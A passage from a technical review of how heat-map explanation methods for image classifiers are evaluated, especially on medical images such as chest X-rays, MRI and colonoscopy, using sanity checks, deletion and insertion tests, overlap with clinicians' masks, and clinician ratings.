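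- Each image combined two small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon. The correct label always came from one group of five classes, which included espresso, and the other photograph was irrelevant. A ResNet-18 reached about 77% accuracy. Its guided map marked only the espresso, while an untrained network and one trained only on ordinary ImageNet gave maps that marked both photographs.

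Plain gradient maps passed these tests as well. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that randomisation gives no reason to prefer them to guided backpropagation, and that the test may be too weak to separate most methods. Their evidence is a set of example maps, with no measurements over many images, but a few clear examples are enough to refute the general claim that guided maps don't depend on the model. The result also fits Zheng and colleagues' view that a guided map shows which information got through the network, since a network trained to ignore one of two photographs may stop passing it on.

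But these experiments test whether a map depends on the model, not whether it depends on the class within one model. In the task with digits and shapes, the map moved because it came from a different network. In the task with pairs of photographs, "baboon" was never a possible answer, so no map could be computed for that class. A chest X-ray classifier has outputs for both cardiomegaly and effusion, so it has to respond to both the heart and the fluid. Guided backpropagation could pass all three tests and still give nearly the same map for both findings.

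### What a similarity score can measure

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, accept that a map should change with the model, but object to ranking methods by how much it changes. Structural similarity compares two maps A and B patch by patch, and one of its factors is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and C is a small constant. If both maps are pure noise, the covariance is zero on average and the whole factor is close to zero. A method that returned random dots would therefore get an excellent score. Plain gradient maps are noisy, which may be part of the reason they do so well.

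A good map also shouldn't change completely when only the upper layers are random. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers can't use the lake, whether their weights are trained or random, so a faithful map leaves it dark in both cases. Strong activations also tend to remain influential when the layers above them are random. Binder and colleagues prove this for a single unit with random weights. By their formula, if one group of activations is at least ten times as strong as another group of the same size, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more.

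Shortcut connections have a similar effect. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes correlated strongly with the original scores because much of the signal bypassed the random layer. A faithful map of the altered network should therefore also stay similar to the original map.

They therefore recommend using randomisation only as a pass-or-fail test. That seems right, but their arguments apply only while some trained layers remain. They don't account for guided backpropagation's failure, because Adebayo and colleagues found its maps unchanged even when every layer was random.

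Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, found another reason some maps survive randomisation. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies that average by the difference between the two images. This multiplication copies the structure of the image into the map. Without it, the structural similarity after randomisation was about half as high. Guided backpropagation doesn't multiply by the image, so this doesn't explain its failure.

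### Deleting and inserting pixels

Deletion and insertion tests keep the trained network and change the image. In a deletion test, one removes the most important pixels first, usually by blurring them or painting them over, and records the class probability after each step. The probability should fall quickly if the map has found pixels the network needs, so a small area under the curve is good. In an insertion test, one starts with a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order. Here the probability should rise quickly, and a large area is good. With n equal steps and a probability of $p_k$ after step k, the area is

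$$\text{AUC}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{p_{k-1}+p_k}{2}$$

Suppose an image has four regions, A, B, C and D. The lesion fills A and B, while C and D are healthy. The network gives the disease a probability of 0.9 if both A and B are visible, and 0.1 otherwise. Map 1 ranks the regions in the order A, C, D, B, and map 2 ranks them in the order C, A, B, D.

| | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Area |
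|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, map 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Deletion, map 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Insertion, map 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Insertion, map 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Map 1 does better on deletion because removing region A alone destroys the prediction. Map 2 does better on insertion because following its ranking restores the whole lesion sooner, even though it starts with healthy tissue. Deletion measures how early a map ranks regions the network needs for its prediction, while insertion measures how early the map has ranked enough regions to support that prediction.

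A map that ranked A and B first would score 0.2 on deletion and 0.6 on insertion. A random order would average 0.33 on both. The averages are equal because removing a random quarter of the image leaves the same kind of input as restoring a random three quarters. So if both tests use the same filling, an informative map should score higher on insertion than on deletion.

Binder and colleagues ran a kind of deletion test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, replacing the 30 most important patches with blurred copies. Their networks included DenseNet-121, the architecture used in CheXNet. Guided backpropagation did substantially better than the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, although it does worse than both in randomisation tests. Both results can hold because a map can mark the edges on which a prediction depends and still look the same for an untrained network, if those edges are the most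 prominent ones in the image.

Deletion tests share a weakness with Score-CAM because both give the model images unlike its training images. Binder and colleagues chose blurring because it keeps the colours and removes only texture, and they note that other ways of replacing the pixels would give different results. The tests also usually track only the predicted class's score. To test class discrimination in a patient with an enlarged heart and fluid around the lung (effusion), one could delete pixels in order of their importance on the effusion map and track the scores for both conditions. If the map is class-discriminative, the effusion score should fall first.

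### Eleven methods on three architectures

The broadest comparison is *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* by Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues (2026). They tested 11 methods on 5,000 ImageNet photographs and ten collections of low-resolution medical images from MedMNIST, which they enlarged to 224 × 224 pixels. The medical collections included CT, ultrasound, microscopy, skin and eye images. The researchers left out the two chest X-ray collections because the results were unstable or the classes too unbalanced.

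They used three kinds of network. ResNet-50 is convolutional, and ViT-Base is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and computes how each patch relates to the others. CLIP's image encoder is also a vision transformer, but its training matched images with text instead of class labels. On ImageNet, Kowsar and colleagues report these areas for Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation:

| Network | Insertion, Grad-CAM | Insertion, guided backpropagation | Deletion, Grad-CAM | Deletion, guided backpropagation |
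|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.630 | 0.368 | 0.165 | 0.056 |
| ViT-Base | 0.525 | 0.257 | 0.138 | 0.163 |
| CLIP | 0.384 | 0.173 | 0.248 | 0.093 |

On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had the best insertion score of all 11 methods and the worst deletion score. The four-region example suggests why. Grad-CAM marks a connected patch, often with some of the surroundings, and restoring that patch gives the network a recognisable piece of the object. Deleting the same patch may remove background pixels that don't matter in some of the early steps. Guided backpropagation marks fine edges all over the object. Removing them damages the whole object quickly, but restoring them alone gives the network only scattered outlines. Some of the damage may also come from the scattered holes left by deletion, which don't look like anything in a normal photograph.

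The two transformers are a poor test of guided backpropagation. Its insertion and deletion scores on them are identical to those of the plain gradient, probably because these networks use a smoother function in place of the ReLU, so the guided rule has nothing to change.

The ImageNet pattern mostly disappears on the medical images. With ResNet-50, guided backpropagation beats Grad-CAM on insertion in seven of the ten collections and on deletion in six. Grad-CAM leads on insertion and trails on deletion in only two, one of retinal scans and one of abdominal CT slices. The differences between collections are hard to interpret. In two of the ten, ResNet-50 put nearly all test images in a single class, so there was little for a map to explain. On breast ultrasound, guided backpropagation scored 0.802 on insertion and 0.917 on deletion. The network apparently stayed confident in its prediction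 even when most of the important pixels were gone, and the map did no better than a random pixel order.

Rankings don't hold across architectures either. Kowsar and colleagues ranked the methods on six measures, including stability under small changes to the image. On average over all the images, Grad-CAM came fourth on ResNet-50, first on ViT-Base and second on CLIP. SmoothGrad, which averages plain gradients over noisy copies of the image, came first on ResNet-50 but eleventh on ViT-Base. On CT images with ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had the worst average rank of the 11 methods.

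These overall ranks need some caution. Two of the six measures have identical published values throughout, although one is defined by the network's confidence and the other by whether its answer is correct, so the ranks count the same result twice. The ranks for ResNet-50 on ImageNet also conflict. The main paper puts Grad-CAM ahead of guided backpropagation, with average ranks of 2.67 and 4.50, while the supplement reverses the order, with 4.50 and 3.83. Only the supplement's ranks follow from its listed scores. The finding that no method is best everywhere probably still holds, because the separate insertion and deletion scores also show it.

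Occlusion, the patch-covering method that Zeiler and Fergus had tried, was the only gradient-free method in the benchmark. It ranked first on CLIP, but we can't infer from this how Score-CAM, Ablation-CAM or Eigen-CAM would perform.

### Score-CAM on brain scans and chest X-rays

Brima and Atemkeng (2024), in *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging*, tested Score-CAM, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++. They trained networks to distinguish three types of brain tumour on MRI, and to sort chest X-rays into normal, lung opacity and COVID-19. Their test, a form of insertion, starts with a blurred image and restores the pixels that the map ranks highest. It measures progress by the image's information content (its entropy) rather than by the number of pixels restored. One curve tracks whether the network's classification is correct, and another tracks the probability it gives the class.

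| | Brain MRI, accuracy curve | Brain MRI, probability curve | Chest X-ray, accuracy curve | Chest X-ray, probability curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score-CAM | 0.084 | 0.579 | 0.000 | 0.491 |
| Random mask | not listed | 0.705 | not listed | 0.683 |

On brain MRI, Score-CAM had the best accuracy curve. XRAI, which ranks whole regions instead of pixels, came second at 0.033, and Grad-CAM was at or near zero. But on the probability curve, a random mask beat every method. On chest X-rays, Grad-CAM scored 0.594 on the probability curve, ahead of Score-CAM but again behind the random mask.

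Brima and Atemkeng suggest that the random mask may have kept some critical regions by chance, but that is unlikely to happen consistently over more than 1,300 brain images. More likely, random pixels spread over a blurred scan give the network a grainy version of the whole picture, while a class activation map restores one sharp patch and leaves the rest blurred. Scattered pixels would then score better on the test whether or not they mattered to the original prediction.

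Score-CAM's lead on brain MRI is weak evidence that it is more faithful than Grad-CAM. The chest X-ray results are even weaker evidence, because the classifier recognised only 7 of the 19 COVID-19 cases in its test set. Brima and Atemkeng also judged the maps by eye and found Score-CAM's among the most focused, but that isn't evidence of faithfulness.

### Faithfulness and clinical sense in a CT study

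Deletion and insertion tests can provide evidence of faithfulness, but they can't show whether a map makes clinical sense. If a pneumonia classifier relied on the metal token in the corner of an X-ray, a map that marked the token would do very well in a deletion test, while one that marked the diseased lobe would do badly.

Brocki, Marchadour and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of importance estimators in deep learning classifiers for Computed Tomography*, measured both properties on the same maps. They trained a ResNet-50 to recognise whether a patient had received a contrast agent, which makes blood vessels stand out on a scan. They chose an easy task deliberately, and the network classified 99.4% of 4,144 test slices correctly. A clinical expert helped them outline the regions a person would use, such as the heart and the aorta, on 290 slices.

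Their faithfulness measure combines two deletion tests. One removes the most important pixels first, and the other removes the least important first. The score is the area between the two accuracy curves. A random map scores zero because the order makes no difference. They filled removed pixels with black if the scan showed contrast agent and with white if it didn't. White patches could look like contrast agent, so some of the drop in accuracy may come from the fill color. Taking the difference between the two curves should cancel part of this effect.

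They averaged each map over regions with similar brightness, then measured its agreement with the expert mask using the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area the two share divided by the sum of their areas.

| Method | Faithfulness | Dice coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Squared SmoothGrad | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Integrated Gradients, black and white reference | 0.57 | 0.64 |
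| Plain gradient | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Deconvnet | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Integrated Gradients, black reference | 0.42 | 0.63 |

The scores are for maps of absolute values. When the signs were kept, the plain gradient's faithfulness fell from 0.49 to 0.01, because pixels with negative values also mattered for the correct answer. The sign of a pixel's gradient shows whether brightening the pixel would raise the class score, not whether the pixel supports the class.

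Integrated Gradients with a black reference had the second-best agreement with the expert, but the lowest faithfulness of any method except the random one. Averaging over regions may have raised its agreement, since the regions follow the outlines of the organs whatever the map contains. Brocki and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the network may use only a few pixels, or pixels outside the expert's masks, so a faithful map would agree poorly with those masks. They tested only one network on one task and included neither class activation maps nor guided backpropagation, so the ranking may not apply to those methods.

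## Comparison with regions drawn by clinicians

An expert mask is the set of pixels a clinician has outlined as showing a finding. Comparing heat maps with such masks measures plausibility and requires no change to the network or the image. Many researchers still skip this comparison. The review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* covers 14 studies, five of which assessed their explanations only qualitatively.

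### How experts make the masks

A clinician marks a finding by tracing its outline or drawing a box around it. A box is quicker to draw but includes healthy tissue. A round tumour fills 79% of the smallest square around it, so a heat map that matched the tumour perfectly would leave about a fifth of the box unmarked.

In *Quantitative evaluation of Saliency-Based Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) methods*, Cerekci, Alis and colleagues (2024) had three breast radiologists with access to the pathology reports agree on boxes around cancers on mammograms. This should make the boxes reliable, but we can't tell how much the radiologists would have disagreed if they had drawn the boxes separately.

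*Alternative Strategies to Generate Class Activation Maps Supporting AI-based Advice* (Pe, Famiglini and colleagues, 2024) used X-rays of fractures in the thoraco-lumbar spine, the vertebrae of the chest and lower back. Two experienced radiologists and two residents each marked the fractures on 27 images. The STAPLE algorithm then merged the four drawings into one mask, giving more weight to the people it estimated to be more reliable.

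In a benchmark on chest X-rays from CheXpert, a large public collection, two radiologists outlined ten kinds of findings to create the reference masks. Three others outlined the same images, so that the researchers could score both people and heat maps against those masks. This was the first time human outlines had been scored this way on X-rays that can show several findings at once.

### Scoring a map against a mask

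Let A be the set of pixels that the heat map marks and M the expert mask. Three common scores are

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|A\cap M|}{|A\cup M|},\qquad \text{coverage}=\frac{|A\cap M|}{|M|},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{|A\cap M|}{|A|}$$

Precision is the share of the marked area that lies inside the mask. Suppose a lesion has 100 pixels. One map marks 30 of them and nothing else, while another marks the whole lesion and 150 healthy pixels around it:

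| | Lesion pixels marked | Healthy pixels marked | IoU | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small map | 30 | 0 | 0.30 | 30% | 100% |
| Large map | 100 | 150 | 0.40 | 100% | 40% |

The less precise map has the higher IoU, even though most of the pixels it marks are healthy. Its IoU would stay higher until it marked more than 233 healthy pixels. If the network used only the 30 pixels in the small map, that map would be the more faithful explanation but would still get the lower score.

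Hit rate depends only on whether the map's brightest point falls inside the mask, not on the size of the marked area. Both maps would count as hits if their brightest points lay in the lesion. The chance that a random point hits equals the lesion's share of the image, so an enlarged heart is much easier to hit than a small nodule. Some researchers also count near misses as hits. Cerekci and colleagues allowed a margin of 15 pixels on 512 × 512 pixel images, which makes the target for a 30 × 30 pixel box nearly four times as large.

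### The cut-off can decide the winner

IoU and coverage require every pixel to be either marked or unmarked, but most heat maps fade from bright to dark, so someone has to choose the value at which a pixel counts as marked.

Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, tested seven methods on 500 images of skin lesions, using a ResNet-18 trained to recognise melanoma. Aksoy rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1 and computed the IoU at different cut-offs. Four of the methods show how much the choice matters:

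| Method | Cut-off 0.3 | Cut-off 0.5 | Cut-off 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.278 | 0.233 | 0.148 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.198 | 0.110 | 0.054 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.186 | 0.127 | 0.067 |
| LIME | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 |

LIME, a gradient-free method, randomly alters parts of the image and fits a linear model to the resulting changes in the output. It scores worse than Grad-CAM at a cut-off of 0.3, better at 0.5, and best of all seven methods at 0.7. LIME's score is the same at every cut-off, apparently because its maps contain only two values, while the areas marked by the other methods shrink as the cut-off rises. The same maps could therefore make a gradient-free method look better or worse than Grad-CAM, depending on the cut-off.

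Aksoy's remedy is to compute the IoU at 19 cut-offs from 0.05 to 0.95 and measure the area under the resulting curve. By this measure, XRAI scores 0.184, LIME 0.141 and Grad-CAM 0.115. (Aksoy took the Grad-CAM maps from an earlier layer than usual, which may have put the method at a disadvantage.)

The area removes the need to pick one cut-off, but it still depends on how a map's brightness is spread. A map that is dark outside the lesion, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1 inside it, matches the mask perfectly at a very low cut-off but has an area of only 0.45. An all-or-nothing map whose IoU never exceeds 0.6 has a larger area, 0.54.

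Aksoy also reports that the cut-off can change results by more than 200 percentage points. That figure comes from comparing a method's IoU at one cut-off with its area, which is on a different scale. LIME's IoU is the same at every cut-off, yet its area is 10% lower because the range of cut-offs is 0.9 wide. The changes in rank are better evidence that the choice of cut-off affects results.

Other researchers have chosen the cut-off differently. Pe and colleagues marked every pixel more than one standard deviation above the map's mean. The CheXpert researchers used Otsu's method, which picks the cut-off that best separates bright pixels from dim ones. When they instead tuned the cut-offs on separate images with known masks, the comparison with the radiologists didn't change significantly.

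In *Bridging visual saliency and large language models for explainable deep learning*, Nguezet, Fute and colleagues (2026) chose a separate cut-off for each test image of a brain tumour. They tried cut-offs that kept between 3% and 30% of the pixels and used the one whose region best matched the true mask. A new patient's tumour has no mask yet, so their scores show the best each map could achieve rather than what a doctor would see.

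### How far clinicians agree with each other

Two clinicians rarely draw the same outline. Suppose one marks 100 pixels and the other 120, with 90 in common. Their intersection over union (IoU) is 90/130, or about 0.69. If the first outline is the reference, a heat map identical to the second would score only 0.69. It would be unreasonable to require a higher score from a heat map, although one may happen to achieve it.

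In the CheXpert benchmark, Grad-CAM's IoU for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, was 128% higher than that of the three additional radiologists. The radiologists' regions must have overlapped poorly with the reference, because their IoU was less than half of Grad-CAM's and IoU can't exceed 1. Grad-CAM's own IoU may therefore have been only moderate. Grad-CAM didn't significantly beat the radiologists on hit rate for any finding, so they probably disagreed more about how far the consolidation extended than about where it was.

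Clinicians disagreed much more in the spine study. Pe and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 if people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 if they agree perfectly. The four clinicians' kappa was 0.025. Limited expertise doesn't seem to explain this, although the study was too small to rule it out. The clinicians also worked with cropped images and couldn't adjust brightness or contrast as they normally would.

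The heat maps covered 26.8% of the merged fracture masks, with an IoU of 7.3%. Clinicians agreed so little that we can infer almost nothing about the quality of the maps from this low IoU. Comparing classes is more useful, because the maps for both classes are measured against the same doubtful masks. The maps for "no fracture" covered 13.2% of the masks, about half as much as the maps for "fracture". This is some evidence of class discrimination, since a class-agnostic method would have covered the same share for both.

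Pe and colleagues made these maps with HiResCAM, which they had selected as the best variant. But their network, a ResNeXt-50, ends in average pooling, so HiResCAM and Grad-CAM should give the same map at its last layer. In the selection, the two methods got identical results on two of the three measures and nearly identical results on the third. The coverage of 26.8% is therefore effectively Grad-CAM's as well. The study doesn't show whether a gradient-free method would have done better, because Pe and colleagues dropped Score-CAM, Ablation-CAM and Eigen-CAM before the comparison with the masks. They say these methods required more computation and performed comparably to faster ones.

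### Grad-CAM against radiologists on chest X-rays

The CheXpert benchmark included Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Eigen-CAM, occlusion, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation. Each classifier was an ensemble of 30 networks. Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121 generally matched the masks best, ahead of the gradient-free Eigen-CAM and occlusion, so the researchers chose this combination for the comparison with the three additional radiologists.

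Averaged over the ten findings, Grad-CAM's IoU was 24.0% lower than the radiologists' in relative terms, and its hit rate was 29.4% lower. Its IoU was significantly lower than the radiologists' for five findings and significantly higher for two, consolidation and atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung). It did worst on lung lesions such as nodules and masses, where its IoU was 76.2% lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate was 65.9% lower.

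An accurate classifier didn't guarantee that its maps matched the regions drawn by clinicians. The network ranked a random X-ray with a support device, such as a tube or pacemaker, above a random one without a device 96.9% of the time. But the IoU for these devices was only 0.163, and the map's brightest point missed them in almost two thirds of the images.

The match, measured by IoU, was better for larger findings and worse for long or irregular ones. Predicted IoU rose by 0.57 from the smallest finding to the largest, and fell by 0.43 from the least elongated to the most elongated. Each calculation used only one feature, so these effects may overlap, because a large finding such as the heart is also compact and a thin one such as a tube is also long.

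The coarse grid explains part of the effect of size. At CheXNet's resolution, a nodule 1.5 cm wide covers roughly 100 pixels at most, while one grid cell covers 1,024. A map that marked only the correct cell would therefore have an IoU of only about 0.1.

A radiologist who inspected the maps with the researchers found that Grad-CAM's patches tended to be much larger than the experts' outlines. When a finding appeared in several places, the map often showed one large area instead of separate ones. Much of the mismatch on these X-rays therefore came from marking too much. This is consistent with the evidence that Grad-CAM can miss part of a lesion, because a large patch in slightly the wrong place can extend beyond the lesion and still leave part of it unmarked.

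For all ten findings, Grad-CAM's IoU was also higher when the network was more confident. The rank correlation across all findings combined was a modest 0.285. But this analysis included false alarms and missed cases, where a map has no overlap with a mask however good the method is, so some of the correlation may reflect that confident predictions are more often correct. When the analysis was limited to correctly detected findings and used hits instead of IoU, the relationship was positive for only four of the ten.

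### Pointing at the usual place

A heat map can match a mask simply because lesions tend to appear in similar places. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, checked for this on two public chest X-ray datasets, one with outlines of pneumothorax and the other with boxes around pneumonia. They averaged all the masks from the training and validation images into one picture of where the finding usually lies, then scored this "average mask" as if it were every patient's heat map. As an upper reference point, they trained two networks on the masks, a U-Net to outline pneumothorax and a RetinaNet to draw boxes around pneumonia.

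To avoid choosing a cut-off, Arun and colleagues moved it through all possible values and plotted precision against coverage. The area under this curve is 1 for a perfect map. For a random one, it is about equal to the finding's share of the image. They tested eight methods on an Inception v3 network. These are the best and worst of them, with the reference points:

| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
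|---|---|---|
| Network trained on masks | 0.404 | 0.596 |
| XRAI (best method) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average mask | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients (worst method) | 0.024 | 0.160 |

The average mask contains no information about the individual patient, but only XRAI beat it. Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM weren't statistically distinguishable from it on pneumothorax, and all three did worse on pneumonia. For locating a pneumothorax, a network trained to outline it is the better tool, as Arun and colleagues recommend, but such a network doesn't explain another network's diagnosis.

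Arun and colleagues also scored maps from networks with random weights. On pneumonia, training improved Grad-CAM's match with the boxes but made no significant difference to guided backpropagation's. Any agreement between guided backpropagation and the pneumonia boxes therefore seems to have come mostly from the image and the architecture. On pneumothorax, training did improve guided backpropagation's match.

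XRAI shows why a good match with the clinicians' masks is not enough. Its maps from a fully randomised network resembled the original maps more than maps of two different X-rays resembled each other, which Arun and colleagues counted as a failure. XRAI builds its maps from whole regions of the image, so they may follow anatomical outlines even if the network has learned nothing. The maps did match the masks less well after randomisation, so training had some effect. Guided backpropagation passed this test but had failed Adebayo and colleagues' version on the same architecture, so the result apparently also depends on the images and the pass mark.

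### Do gradient-free methods match better?

On mammograms, the gradient-free method, Eigen-CAM, did no better than Grad-CAM. Cerekci and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to detect breast cancer and tested it on images from 748 women. The hit rate was 41% for Grad-CAM, 35% for Eigen-CAM and 30% for Grad-CAM++, but the differences were not statistically significant. The results hardly changed when they looked only at cancers the network had detected, so missed cancers don't explain the low scores.

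The scores reported by Cerekci and colleagues may understate what the methods can do on a single image. Mammography takes two views of each breast, and their network received both as two channels of one image. A class activation method then produces a single map for both views. A cancer often appears in different places in the two views, and the map's brightest point can hit both only if those places are close together.

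The results for brain tumours were similar. Nguezet and colleagues compared three methods on a network that distinguishes three types of tumour on MRI. The average IoU was 0.155 for Score-CAM, 0.157 for Grad-CAM and 0.259 for Grad-CAM++. Score-CAM had beaten Grad-CAM in Brima and Atemkeng's insertion test on brain MRI, but it did not agree better with tumour outlines here. The scores are low considering that the researchers used the true mask to choose each cut-off and had also trained the network to outline tumours. They recommend deriving outlines from heat maps where masks are scarce, but their own procedure needs masks for both steps.

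Eigen-CAM did beat Grad-CAM on colonoscopy images. Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco (2026), in *endoExplain*, tested five methods on 1,000 images with outlined polyps. They marked the brightest 20% of each map, which keeps the marked area the same size for every method, and included two simple comparisons, a random map and a blurred spot in the centre of the image. The results for their main network, an EfficientNet-B0, were:

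| | Hit rate | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Eigen-CAM | 54.6% | 0.269 |
| HiResCAM | 59.8% | 0.219 |
| Grad-CAM | 23.6% | 0.126 |
| Centred spot | 48.1% | 0.253 |
| Random map | 16.8% | 0.083 |

Eigen-CAM's IoU was more than twice Grad-CAM's, but only slightly higher than that of a spot fixed for every patient. Doctors steer the camera towards a polyp, so polyps are often near the centre of the image. Because Eigen-CAM doesn't depend on the class, it may mark the polyp even if the network doesn't use it as evidence.

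The network was poor at recognising these polyps. Its training images included 702 polyps that doctors had lifted and dyed for removal but only 19 ordinary ones, and all 1,000 test images showed ordinary polyps. The network scored only 172 of them at 0.90 or higher. On those 172, the hit rate was 96% for Eigen-CAM and 94% for HiResCAM, compared with 49% for Grad-CAM. HiResCAM uses gradients, so avoiding gradients can't explain the higher hit rates.

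The gap between HiResCAM and Grad-CAM is odd, because EfficientNet-B0 ends in average pooling, and the two methods should agree when the maps are computed just before the pooling. The maps were presumably computed slightly earlier, such as before the last activation function. Grad-CAM might have done much better if its maps had been computed one step later.

Studies of tissue under the microscope are inconclusive. In *Beyond Occlusion*, Krebs, Obdržálek and colleagues (2025) compared five methods on 87 prostate biopsies from ten patients, using cancer outlines drawn by pathologists. They measured the share of each map's total strength that fell inside the outline, which requires no cut-off. HiResCAM and Grad-CAM++ agreed clearly better with the outlines than occlusion, the gradient-free method their laboratory had been using. Occlusion also took about 27 minutes for a slide that HiResCAM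 processed in just over two.

Krebs and colleagues didn't test Grad-CAM, but their results for CAM can be used in its place. Their network ends in global max-pooling, which replaces each feature map with its largest value, followed by one layer of weights. With this design, as with average pooling, Grad-CAM's map would differ from CAM's only in the final ReLU. CAM matched the outlines less well than Grad-CAM++ did, but about equally well when only the brightest areas were counted. Overall, Krebs and colleagues judged CAM better than occlusion.

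A pathologist who examined the maps found that both CAM and HiResCAM picked out the relevant cancer patterns, but that HiResCAM produced many more false positives. HiResCAM's maps had still agreed well with the outlines, perhaps because an outline around a whole tumour doesn't separate the informative cells inside it from the ordinary ones.

Farsi, ZainEldin and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning for Pathology*, report by far the best overlap. They used Eigen-CAM with a network that sorts small images of colorectal tissue into eight types, and found an IoU above 0.7 in 92.3% of correctly classified test images. They didn't test Grad-CAM, so the result can't show that Eigen-CAM is better. It's also unclear what they compared the maps with, because they describe a tissue label for each image but no outlines within the images. If the tissue type fills most of an image, a map that marks most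 of the image would score well without locating anything.

Blake, Chockler and colleagues (2023), in *MRxaI*, argue for black-box tools, which work with any classifier because they need only its output. *Explainable AI for the Classification of Brain MRIs* compares the output of such tools with clinicians' annotations. The black-box tool ReX had an average Dice coefficient of 0.42 (standard deviation 0.20), against 0.33 (standard deviation 0.22) for Grad-CAM, and the paper describes the two as comparable. Most of the other black-box tools did poorly at their default settings.

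### A poor match may be the model's fault

When a map misses the lesion, an overlap score can't show whether the method described the network badly or the network relied on something else, such as a chest tube. Arun and colleagues point out that much of the tube may lie outside a pneumothorax mask. A network could also use signs that have no single location, such as small lung volumes or the use of a portable X-ray machine. Both suggest a patient in a hospital bed, who is more likely to have pneumonia.

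The score depends on the model, so a comparison of methods on one trained network may not hold for another. Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco trained nine networks, three for each of three architectures, and applied Grad-CAM to the same 172 polyp images. The brightest point missed the polyp in 10.5% of images with one network and in 93.0% with another. Eigen-CAM's miss rate varied less, from 4.1% to 25.0%. In the CheXpert benchmark, the ensemble gave a better IoU than the best single network for every finding with the same explanation method.

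Testing the same maps in two ways can help separate the method's faults from the model's. Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco replaced the brightest 20% of each map's pixels with an average colour and recomputed the raw polyp score. Over all 1,000 images, this lowered the score by an average of 0.32 for HiResCAM but raised it by 0.19 for Eigen-CAM, even though Eigen-CAM had the best IoU. So for many of these images, Eigen-CAM may have marked the polyp while the network's score depended on something else.

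That conclusion is tentative, because removing the same number of random pixels lowered the score by 0.56, more than removing the pixels selected by any of the maps. Removing scattered pixels may disrupt the whole image, as it probably did in the ImageNet deletion tests.

An inexact copy of a map can match clinicians' regions better than the original does. Pe and colleagues trained additional networks to imitate their HiResCAM maps, and the imitations covered 31.5% of the fracture masks, compared with 26.8% for the originals. With 27 images, this difference could be due to chance. In any case, there's no reason to think that an imperfect copy describes the classifier better than the map it was trained to reproduce.

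The masks are also limited because they show where the disease is rather than which pixels a clinician weighs most. A pneumothorax mask covers the whole pocket of air, but a radiologist may recognise the condition mainly from the thin line at the edge of the collapsed lung. A heat map that marked only this line would have an IoU near zero, even though it closely matched the evidence the radiologist used. To measure this agreement, researchers would have to ask clinicians to mark what they relied on, much as Brocki and colleagues did in their CT study.

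## Clinicians' ratings of heat maps and their effect on diagnosis

Researchers who involve clinicians use one of two designs. In a rating study, clinicians score heat maps, usually on a five-point scale. In a reader study, they make diagnoses with the maps and ideally also without them, and the researchers check the diagnoses against a known answer. Both designs are rare. *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2022) reviewed 102 works that applied or proposed explanation methods for medical images. Of these, 35% had evaluated the explanations only with computed scores, 8% with physicians, and 5% with both.

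Ratings measure plausibility and perceived usefulness, but not faithfulness, because the raters can't see what the network computed.

### Eleven methods on X-rays of dogs

The most direct comparison of Grad-CAM with gradient-free methods comes from veterinary medicine. Dusza, Banzato and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative evaluation of CAM methods for enhancing explainability in veterinary radiography*, trained a ResNet-18 on side-view X-rays of dogs to recognise nine findings, such as cardiomegaly and pleural effusion. Three practising vets rated the heat maps. They had about 15, 5 and 2 years of experience with such images, and none was a board-certified radiologist.

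The questionnaire had 54 sections, or six X-rays per finding. Each section named the finding and showed the X-ray with eleven heat maps in random order. The vets chose the best map, once for its colours and once for its location, and rated these favourites from 1 to 5. Then they rated how similar each of the other maps was to the favourite, also from 1 to 5. The favourite itself got a 5 for similarity.

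The published averages come from this last step, so they measure similarity to each vet's favourite, not usefulness. A vet who disliked all eleven maps still had to pick one and give it a 5. A method also gains if it produces maps much like the favourite, as Eigen-CAM and EigenGradCAM may do for each other. (EigenGradCAM applies Eigen-CAM's decomposition to activations multiplied by their gradients, so unlike Eigen-CAM it takes the class into account.)

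The methods differed significantly for only three of the nine findings. One was cardiomegaly. The others were an alveolar pattern, where fluid or cells fill the air sacs, and a bronchial pattern, where the walls of the airways look thickened:

| Method | Cardiomegaly | Alveolar pattern | Bronchial pattern | All nine findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
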